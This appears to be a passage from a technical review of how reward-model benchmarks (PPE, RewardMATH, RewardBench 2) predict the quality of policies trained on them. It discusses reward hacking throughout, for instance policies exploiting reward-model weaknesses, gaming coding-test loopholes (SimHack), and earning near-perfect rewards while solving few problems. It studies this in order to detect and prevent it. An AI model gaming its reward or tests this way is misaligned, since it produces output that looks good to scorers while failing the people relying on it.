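| Row-wise Pearson correlation | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Spearman's coefficient over systems | −0.05 | −0.62 |

Skywork-Gemma-27B shows that a reward model can rank systems well and still be poor at training one. It had the highest Spearman coefficient of the nine, ranking the 20 systems almost exactly as the voters did, but the lowest accuracy on single votes. Its errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers per system, but not in the same way in DPO, because every wrongly ordered pair becomes a training example. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's own summary,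 suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman's coefficient to choose a judge for comparing models.

The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, higher than the 0.71 for accuracy on all the votes, presumably because it comes from one category of prompts or a way of combining categories. The choice matters, since accuracy on votes about code has a correlation of 0.79 with the Arena scores, and accuracy on votes about maths has a correlation of 0.57.

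Frick and colleagues also tried to predict the Arena score from a reward model's weakest category. They measured accuracy in six overlapping categories (hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, code, maths and pairs of similar answers) and standardised each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They summarised each reward model by a low, middle or high value among its six. Using lower values predicted the Arena score better, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. They argue that this is because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

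Nemotron and OffsetBias illustrate the idea. Their overall accuracy is almost the same, at 59.3% and 59.1%. OffsetBias is mediocre everywhere, while Nemotron is about average for the group on maths and well below average on code. Nemotron's policy finished 28 points behind OffsetBias's. The idea is sensible, but nine reward models are far too few to establish a rise from 0.71 to 0.80.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Training with Skywork-Gemma-27B produced a policy no better than the starting one, although a later version of that reward model scores 94.3% on RewardBench. The nine models were all near the top of that leaderboard, and small differences among models with similar scores may reflect chance or training data that happen to resemble the test. The correlation might well have been positive if the trial had included some poor reward models, so this result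 doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score does harm.

The smaller of the two InternLM2 models produced the better policy, by 31 points. Accuracy on votes ranks the two models correctly, but by only one percentage point. AUC and the average best-of-k score both rank them incorrectly. The smaller model is better on maths (an AUC of 0.718 against 0.691) but much worse on code (0.464 against 0.574), where it tends to score wrong programs above right ones. An average over five benchmarks gives code a fifth of the weight, which may be too much for this trial.

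### Why best-of-k did not come out ahead

Accuracy on pairs predicted what people preferred after training better than best-of-k tests did, although best-of-k tests should have an advantage because they examine the answer that optimisation will favour. Frick and colleagues suggest the reason is DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers. They argue that summaries of the best-of-k curve may matter little for such a method and could be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

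Under PPO, a policy can find a rare kind of answer that the reward model overrates and produce it constantly. In this trial, each reward model scored 16 answers per prompt only once, before training, and the unmodified Llama model wrote them all. If one answer in 1,000 were of the overrated kind, it would appear among the 16 on only about 1.6% of prompts, or about 130 of the 8,000 training pairs. The policy could not find more during training because the reward model did not score its new answers. A reward model whose curve falls at large k, such as InternLM2-7B, could therefore still produce one of the best policies.

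*WildReward* (2026) offers some support for the view that training of this kind applies little pressure. DPO on answers collected beforehand gave almost no improvement, whereas DPO on fresh answers scored during training improved the policy. The paper recommends the second method for testing reward models.

But low pressure may not be the main explanation, because the two metrics differ in more than format. Accuracy on votes measures how well a reward model predicts what Arena users like, and Arena users also judged the policies, while the best-of-k curves measure correctness. On the correctness set, where both formats use the same answers, pair accuracy correlates at 0.60 with the Arena scores and the average best-of-k score at 0.59. That is practically no difference, and switching the standard from correctness to votes made a larger one. A best-of-k test on human votes might have predicted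 better still, but PPE doesn't have one because each vote compares only two answers.

The score at k = 32 did worse than pair accuracy on the same answers, at 0.45. This fits the argument about low pressure, because the training data used the best of 16, and k = 32 tests a harder choice than any the trial required.

### How far nine reward models can go

Accuracy on votes had a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The average best-of-k score had a correlation of 0.59, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.90. The intervals mostly overlap, so the trial can't show that accuracy on votes is the better predictor.

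The interval for 0.77 is also too optimistic, because Frick and colleagues tried many metrics and reported the best. They compared seven metrics in each of seven categories of votes and five metrics on each of five correctness benchmarks, 74 combinations in all. A metric with no predictive value would reach 0.77 by luck less than 1% of the time, but at least one of 74 such independent metrics would do so about 43% of the time. The real metrics overlap heavily, so the chance is lower than 43%, but still well above 1%.

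The correlation depends heavily on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracies on votes and produced the two best policies. Without them, it falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Part of that fall is expected, because removing the two best models narrows the range and would weaken almost any correlation. But several of PPE's authors also built Athene, and Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, notes that it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B trained on data like those in PPE. If it did learn from Arena-style votes, that would help it both on the benchmark and in training a policy for Arena users. The correlation would then be real, but it would mostly be evidence that a reward model should learn from the kind of people who will judge the result.

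Wang also objects to the correctness set. When a program can check the answer, a developer can train directly on that check and has less need of a reward model. This objection doesn't apply to the votes.

Users' taste for long, heavily formatted answers could also have produced some of the agreement, since it affects both the benchmark's votes and the votes on the policies. Frick and colleagues therefore recalculated the Arena scores, adjusting statistically for length and Markdown formatting. The order of the policies hardly changed. The correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, to 0.66 by the published scores, while the correctness metrics predicted about as well as before. Style therefore explains only a little of accuracy's lead over the correctness metrics.

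Each reward model was also used in only one training run. The margins of error on the Arena scores account for chance variation in the votes, but not for how much a second run with the same reward model might have differed.

The correlations in this trial guarantee nothing in the worst case, which is the case Viola asks about. A correlation over nine reward models would have to exceed 0.82 to rule out choosing the worst one. A developer who picked the top reward model by accuracy, AUC or the average best-of-k score would still have chosen Athene-RM-70B each time and got the best policy. Picking by Spearman's coefficient would have led to Skywork-Gemma-27B. So the trial gives a developer good reason not to choose a reward model by how well it ranks systems, and much weaker reasons to prefer any one of the other metrics.

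### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full trial, which trained a policy on each of a range of reward models and collected blind votes from the public. Later studies have changed at least one main part of that design, so the result still rests on reward models from 2024, one 8-billion-parameter policy and one training method.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, come closest, because they used PPE's votes as one of their tests of generative reward models. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning and evaluated them on automatic benchmarks instead of with human voters. Two of the reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, matched 65.2% and 65.1% of the votes and were also nearly level on two other benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its rewards rose steadily.

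Frick and colleagues had warned that their findings might not hold for this kind of training. The result doesn't cleanly refute those findings, though, because training with a reward model can produce a model that Arena users like better without raising its scores on tests of science and code.

*R-Align* also shows that even strong judges have little room to improve on the vote test. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 69.8% of the votes, barely more than the best combination of judges in 2024, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro matched 62.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on RewardBench 2, with 92.0% against 90.1% for its predecessor, so it is not a weaker judge in general. Single votes depend a lot on who is voting, so a difference of a few points on this test may reflect the voters' tastes more than the judges' ability.

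*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models, more than the PPE trial, and trained a policy with each using GRPO. Accuracy on its own cultural knowledge benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, a correlation of at least 0.77. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. Both tests measure accuracy, so the difference came from their content. Malik and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with the results of policies trained by PPO, but again without human votes.

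*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used data from real users but tested only one reward model, which predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a heart. The team checked it against past live tests of ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They averaged each version's rewards over 10,000 fixed prompts, and these averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among users. This tests how well the reward model ranks systems, an ability that had almost no relationship with usefulness for training in the PPE trial. None of the ten versions had been trained on the reward being tested.

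When Han and colleagues trained on this reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. In this case, a reward model that ranked systems well was also useful for training. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness score more, and too much optimisation produced policies that ended their answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

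## Can a fixed test foresee that a policy will exploit the reward model?

A fixed test measures the reward model's errors only on the answers it contains. Before training, Meta's chatbot presumably ended few answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", so a test made of its ordinary answers would hardly have covered them. A test also counts overrating and underrating an answer as equal errors, but optimisation makes the policy write overrated answers more and more often and stop writing underrated ones.

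Suppose a policy produces an answer that the reward model overrates once in 100,000 attempts. If each policy-gradient update raises the answer's odds by 10%, the policy will produce it half the time after about 120 updates. A test with 30,000 of the policy's original answers has only a 26% chance of including it, and one more error among 30,000 would barely change the score.

### What a low test error guarantees

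Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a very low average error on a data distribution and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that its gold reward is far below the best achievable. This can happen when some bad policy behaves in ways that the data almost never include.

A policy can exploit a reward model that has a low average error on a fixed test. Suppose gold rewards run from 0 to 1, and the worst answer, with a gold reward of 0, makes up one in 10,000 of the test answers. If the reward model gives that answer 1.01 and every other answer its exact gold reward, its average error is about 0.0001, but the policy that maximises its reward always writes the worst answer.

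The proof also shows that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data include every possible answer. If each answer has a probability of at least p in the test and the average error is below δ × p, then every answer's error is below δ, and the answer the reward model scores highest is at most 2δ worse than the best one. This guarantee is useless in practice for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so p can't exceed 10^−470.

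Fluri and colleagues also show that regularisation, such as a KL penalty, does not remove the problem. Suppose the starting policy writes a worthless answer once in a million attempts, the penalty weight λ is 0.1, and the reward model scores that answer 2 and all others 0. The reward model's average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.000002. But the best policy under the penalty multiplies the worthless answer's odds by e^(2/0.1), about 485 million, and so writes it 99.8% of the time.

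These results establish that such reward models exist, not that ordinary training produces them. How often it does is a question for experiments.

### The curves of 2022

The first careful measurements came from Gao and colleagues, who tracked the gold reward while they optimised against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They described the results with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

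best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

In best-of-n sampling, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that the second formula can't hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.

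The best-of-k formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for 60,000. So a gold-scored best-of-k curve can, at least sometimes, be extended to larger k than an experimenter can run. But β has little influence at small k. Suppose one reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.1, and another has α = 1.1 and β = 0.15. At 32 answers the second scores higher, 1.36 to 1.33. The curves cross at about 150 answers, and at 60,000 the first leads by 2.16 to 1.98. A small error in estimating β from a best-of-32 test would hide the crossing.

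Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In their experiments, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

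They also tested whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this, using gold rewards at n = 1,000. The conditions were favourable, because all the reward models learned from the same gold labels and the policy had written the answers in both the training and test pairs.

### Similar accuracy, different curves

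Wen and colleagues drew the same kind of curves for their ten reward models. As best-of-n sampling moved further from the starting policy, the gold reward hardly fell when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels. It fell noticeably for nearly all the reward models under test when it came from the model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, even though some of the reward models compared in the two cases had similar accuracy.

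Independent normal noise alone can't make the gold reward fall, so Wen and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error were involved. A gold model trained on many wrong labels may also have had quirks that the others did not share, in which case the fall partly reflects those quirks. Either way, accuracy did not distinguish the two cases.

Good results under best-of-n sampling don't guarantee good results under PPO either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models performed similarly when they picked the best of n answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When the same Llama model was trained with PPO, it soon exploited two of the three reward models, and its gold reward dropped quickly. Wahi (2026) gives a general reason in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: the location of a scoring defect affects which behaviour each optimisation method favours,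 so the methods can't be ranked by risk using only distance from the starting policy.

### RewardMATH

Sunghwan Kim and colleagues built two sets of tests with exploitation in mind, both for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The first, RewardMATH, from *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, uses MATH500, the same 500 competition problems as RewardBench's maths section. For each problem, a reward model scores one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, and passes only if the correct one gets the highest reward. Random scores would pass 10% of the time. A second measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit when the correct solution comes second or third.

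The wrong solutions in RewardMATH come from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). The correct solution is a human one that GPT-4 rewrote step by step so that it looks like the others. This makes the test much harder. *AceMath* (2024) reports scores above 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs, but about 30% or lower for most models on RewardMATH. Most language-model judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade.

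The small reward model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b scored 95.1% on RewardBench's maths pairs, where the correct solution is short and human-written. When Kim and colleagues replaced only the correct solutions with longer machine-written versions, its score dropped to 20.2%. Its original score evidently depended on the style of the solutions, probably their length. When it had to pick the correct solution over nine wrong ones from various models, it scored 7.0%, below the 10% expected by chance.

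The RewardMATH project page reports a strong correlation with the results of optimised policies for RewardMATH and only a weak one for RewardBench. A later paper by the same group, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, includes a test of the same form and gives scores for 14 public reward models. Those scores yield the following squared correlations (r²) with results for the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B:

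| Outcome | One right and nine wrong | RewardBench's maths pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy on Gaokao exam problems | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on MATH500 after PPO (ten reward models) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The result in the first row doesn't depend on the two best models, both process reward models, since r² is still 0.88 without them. The second row is the more demanding check because the first uses the same problems for the test and the outcome. The Oasst model had the lowest best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 of all 14 models, at 26.2%, despite its excellent score on RewardBench.

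### Measuring the drift

Predicting which reward model picks well is not quite the same as predicting exploitation. For the second, Kim and colleagues defined a degree of overoptimization, γ. (Wen and colleagues use the same name for a different ratio.) To measure it, they fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the reward of the picks for n up to 1,024 and, separately, to the gold reward of the same picks:

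γ = area between the reward curve and the gold curve / area under the gold curve

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. For MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, with correctness as the gold reward, γ ranged from 0.42 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, a process reward model, to 0.99 for the Oasst model. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less computation would be useful.

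However, γ does not separate a reward model that a policy exploits from one that is merely noisy. Suppose the reward model's score equals d. If the gold reward is d × (1 − 0.2 × d), it peaks at d = 2.5 and then falls. If the gold reward is two-thirds of d, it keeps rising. Measured up to d = 2.5, which is about as far as picking the best of 1,024 answers reaches, both cases have a γ of 0.5. A test that predicts γ well may therefore be predicting mainly how good the picks are, and could still miss a later collapse in the gold reward.

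### How to build the test

The 16 test designs that Kim and colleagues compared differ in who wrote the answers, how many there are and how the score is computed. Some of them isolate one choice at a time, as these values of r² with γ show for each policy:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from RewardBench | 0.18 | 0.12 |
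| One GPT-4o rewrite | One from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three from various models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

In the last three rows, a reward model passes a problem only if every right answer outscores every wrong one.

Kim and colleagues draw three rules from such comparisons. The right and wrong answers should differ in correctness but otherwise as little as possible, especially in length and number of steps. Each prompt should have several comparisons. The answers should come from many models, because restyling one answer adds little variety. The third and fourth rows support this last rule well, since both compare three wrong answers with the same right one. When a single model supplied the wrong answers, r² depended on which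 model it was, ranging from 0.50 to 0.75 across four models with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy.

Further tests of the approach on code and safety used nine reward models, three right and three wrong answers per prompt, and best-of-16 sampling. On code, the approach predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the results, but the linear relationship was not significant. RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

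### A warning about the measure itself

Kim and colleagues recommend using γ to check a benchmark, but warn against designing one only to maximise its correlation with γ. Up to a point, designs that predicted γ better also predicted PPO results better, but the designs that predicted γ best predicted PPO results somewhat less well. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design, since γ depends on the optimisation method and its settings.

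The warning is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. The published scores compare two ways of scoring the same six answers per problem. Counting how many of the nine right–wrong pairs the reward model orders correctly predicts PPO results with an r² of 0.83, while requiring all nine to be correct lowers the r² to 0.74. The comparison covers only ten reward models, and their policies' accuracies after PPO ranged from 26.0% to 30.2%. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a steady signal than on a perfect top pick, which may be right, but these runs can't establish it.

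The PPO runs also put little pressure on the reward models, because they used a KL penalty and a low learning rate. The two process reward models with the highest scores on the test with nine wrong answers, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, produced two of the best policies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) put models from the same two families under much more pressure and found that a policy trained to maximise such scores can earn nearly perfect rewards while solving less than 4% of the problems. These graders rewarded text that sounded like careful reasoning. The wrong solutions in a fixed test come from other models' attempts to solve the problem, and nothing rewarded those models for writing such text instead.

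### Forecasts from the policy's own answers

If a fixed set of answers goes out of date as the policy changes, one can sample fresh answers from the policy instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a related problem in training reward models. Models trained on off-policy answers, which came from other language models, improved on validation data of the same kind, but this did not improve results on the task they were meant to serve.

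Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used on-policy answers to predict what a policy will do after its developer changes the reward model. They sample answers from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For any feature of an answer, such as its number of headings, the forecast is

change in feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of covariance(feature, change in reward)

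where κ depends on the learning rate and the length of training. If the answers with more headings gain the most reward from the edit, the policy will write more headings. The same formula forecasts the gold reward, or the gap between reward and gold reward, if that quantity takes the place of the feature. A covariance equals the correlation times both standard deviations, so the forecast combines good ordering with a wide spread of rewards. Razin and colleagues found that these two properties together predicted early gains best in their main experiment.

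To test the formula, Wang and colleagues altered how much reward models valued headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They did 54 training runs from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and fixed every forecast beforehand. Two stronger reward models supplied the gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the edits' forecast effects on the gap between reward and gold reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with their actual effects. By step 200, the order of these edits had reversed. Three upgrades that a developer might realistically make kept their order.

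The reversal seems to result from how far the policy moves during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint, the incentive had sometimes grown or changed sign, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement during training. With two of the eight edits, answer length grew out of control, until 48% and 30% of answers hit the length limit. The main analysis of features excluded both edits under a rule set in advance. That exclusion is fair, but developers most need to foresee runaway cases like these.

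Even measuring exploitation directly before training may not predict how soon it will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied coding tasks with known loopholes that let a policy earn reward without solving the problem. The reward came from automatic checks, not a learned reward model. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploited a loophole. Policies that exploited loopholes more often before training did not necessarily reach onset earlier. For the same starting policy, onset also varied with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of attempts per prompt.

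Deng and colleagues use a simulator to predict the onset of exploitation. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit a loophole or do neither. At every step it draws attempts from these probabilities and then updates them, using rules fitted to ten real training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used it to predict onset for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across set-ups was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs.

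Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find an order for the training prompts that delayed the onset of the exploit by 96.6%. But fitting the simulator requires a detector that recognises the exploit in the reference runs. A developer who doesn't know the reward model's weakness has no such detector, and the smaller policy may never find a weakness that the larger one will exploit.

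## Why have benchmarks moved from pairs to several candidates, and was it the format that helped?

Few developers have a simulator or a detector of this kind. Most choose a reward model from a public leaderboard, and the tests behind the leaderboards have changed. RewardBench and RM-Bench, both from 2024, compare two answers at a time, while many later benchmarks compare four or more.

### What the builders wanted to fix

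The best-known of these is RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They had several complaints about the older tests.

The top scores on the first RewardBench had bunched together. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed closely for reward models they had trained themselves, but less well for other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that those developers had fitted their models to the old benchmark.

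Most benchmarks also reused prompts from the tests that researchers run on trained policies. If a reward model is tested on the same maths problems as the policy, a correlation between their scores may partly reflect the shared problems. Reward models had improved on benchmarks, but their usefulness was still in doubt because researchers reported that simpler methods such as DPO often worked better than training against a reward model.

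The last complaint was that guessing scores 50% on pairs, which leaves less room for improvement than the 25% it scores on a test with four answers. Suppose a reward model recognises the right answer on 80% of prompts and guesses on the rest. It will score 90% on pairs and 85% with four answers. If it improves to recognising 90%, its score rises by 5 points on pairs and by 7.5 points with four answers. Under this simple model, about 1,600 pairs measure the 80% as precisely as 1,000 prompts with four answers. But the pairs contain 3,200 answers and the four-answer prompts contain 4,000, so the lower chance level does not save any labelling.

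Only the complaint about guessing directly concerns the number of candidates. Benchmarks could have added new prompts and harder wrong answers while keeping pairs. Other builders justify larger sets by how people use reward models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports accuracy in both formats and describes best-of-4 accuracy as the stricter score and as a measure of how useful a reward model is for picking answers.

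### How RewardBench 2 was made

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. The team compared its prompts with 20 widely used test sets and found no overlap. The answers came from 20 different models, because reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the team checked |
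|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain a factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then by hand |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong result | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should decline | Written criteria, then by hand |
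| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The method only, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong where many answers are right | By hand |

Outside Ties, every item has one right and three wrong answers. Some models made the factual errors unprompted, and others were instructed to insert them. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect, but there were too few to fill the section, so the team used both kinds. An item's difficulty therefore depends on how its wrong answers were made as well as on how many there are.

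The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in precise instruction following counts almost three times as much as one in safety. Precise instruction following has only 160 prompts, so a score of 40% there has a standard error of about 4 points. For the overall score of a good model, the standard error is a little over 1 point. Eight of the top entries in the published results score between 75.3 and 76.7, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish them.

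Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, fell from 94.3% to 75.3%. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain. The best overall model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% in that domain.

### Does the score predict results in use?

Malik and colleagues first tested the benchmark against best-of-16 sampling. A fine-tuned Llama model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering maths, code, general knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of the picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive, and scores in the maths domain predicted results on maths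 and code well.

If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from 0.82 to 0.91. But the team had trained 120 reward models, mostly from a few related base models and two preference datasets, and included many of them in its evaluations. Near-copies of one model add little evidence. The team had also trained some models on deliberately reversed labels, and such bad models raise almost any correlation. The paper gives separate results for 17 of the team's models, including three trained on reversed labels. On these figures, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.91 for all 17 and 0.65 without those three.

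The 0.87 applies to a policy whose answers vary a lot in quality. The team also tried stronger policies, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the picks differed little.

For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with each of the 17 reward models. They averaged each policy's results over nine tasks and reported the best checkpoint. The starting policy scored 54.1.

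| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

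The benchmark separated the bad reward models from the adequate ones but could not rank the adequate ones. Among the nine in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26. With so few reward models, the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. There was also little difference in results to predict, because the nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other, although their reward models' scores differed by up to 18.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one.

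The three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best best-of-16 results. But in PPO, the top-scoring one raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, and a second setting of the KL penalty did not close the gap. The policy and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descend from the same Llama base model, so the mismatch between the policy and the reward model is smaller than it sounds. The paper does not establish why this mismatch matters so much, and three reward models are limited evidence. The result fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

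Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply downloading the top model for PPO. They suggest using its data and training settings to train a base model related to one's own policy. They are more confident about other uses. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of the team, recommends the benchmark for choosing a reward model for sampling or filtering data.

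### What did the extra answers contribute?

RewardBench 2 differs from its predecessor in its prompts, answers, domains and number of candidates, so comparing the two cannot show the effect of each change. But other studies have scored the same or similar material both in pairs and in sets of several candidates.

Lai and colleagues, who tested generative reward models, turned RewardBench 2 into pairs. Three of their judges also have published scores in the original format, one from Malik and colleagues and two from *Skill-RM*:

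| Judge | As pairs | Original format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 70.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84.2% | 71.0% |

The comparison is rough, because different teams ran the tests and the original score includes the special rule for Ties. Still, the drop of 11 to 18 points suggests that the format alone could account for most of the 20-point fall in scores. As pairs, the new prompts would have produced scores almost as bunched near the top as the old ones did, since most of the models Lai and colleagues tested scored close to 90%.

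Lower scores leave room for improvement, but the new format is a better guide only if it ranks reward models differently and its ranking is closer to their usefulness. On the 17 reward models from the PPO experiment, RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with the first RewardBench and at 0.96 with RM-Bench. The reversed-label models inflate these figures, but the correlation with the first RewardBench is still 0.90 without them. The agreement may be weaker for other developers' models, which are the ones that may have been tuned to the old test.

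Malik and colleagues also published the 17 models' scores on three other tests, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. Their figures give these Pearson correlations with results in use:

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, without reversed labels (14 models) | PPO, all 17 models | PPO, the nine adequate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.32 |
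| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.44 |

RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results better than its predecessor did, but RM-Bench and PPE's votes, which both use pairs, predicted them better still. This order would be surprising if having four candidates were what made a test predictive. But with only 14 reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 correlation runs from 0.18 to 0.88, so the order could easily differ in another sample.

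The high correlations in the middle column depend, for every benchmark, on a single reward model, whose policy fell to 38.0. Without that model, all five correlations lie between 0.08 and 0.36. None of the benchmarks ranked the nine adequate reward models usefully for a developer using PPO. Malik and colleagues also point out that the poor results of the Llama-based reward models were a problem for all the benchmarks.

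A benchmark can also spread out crowded scores without adding candidates. Lai and colleagues kept the pairs but required each judge to give a sound reason as well as the right verdict. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation and then checked whether the judge's explanation rested on the same grounds. A judge would fail if it correctly chose the kinder of two replies but did so because that reply had bullet points. On the pairs from RewardBench 2, the judges' accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 93.4% on verdicts alone, and from 56.0% to 90.4% when a sound reason was also required.

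The stricter score separates two judges with nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 88.5% and 87.9% of the pairs, but did so for a sound reason on only 56.0% and 70.2%. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B did not. This is only one comparison between two judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, but that means little because it did the marking, against its own explanations. The method also works only for judges that explain their choices, so it can't replace best-of-4 accuracy for scalar reward models.

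### Newer benchmarks

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for counselling conversations that uses both formats, with 6,948 pairs and 6,945 lists of one right and four wrong answers. The right answer is always the counsellor's reply from the source case. Language models wrote the wrong answers and were instructed to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client.

Across 16 models, average accuracy was 78% on pairs and 54% on lists. Zhou, Chen and colleagues conclude that pairs may overestimate how well a reward model would do in practice. Part of the gap comes from the difference in chance level, which is 50% for pairs and 20% for lists of five. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the averages are 55% for pairs and 43% for lists.

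The two formats rank the nine scalar reward models in the same order, except that two adjacent models swap places. The rankings of language-model judges change more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, is ninth of the 16 models on pairs and first on lists. So the format may matter more for choosing a judge, although the way the answers are presented to a judge can also change its results.

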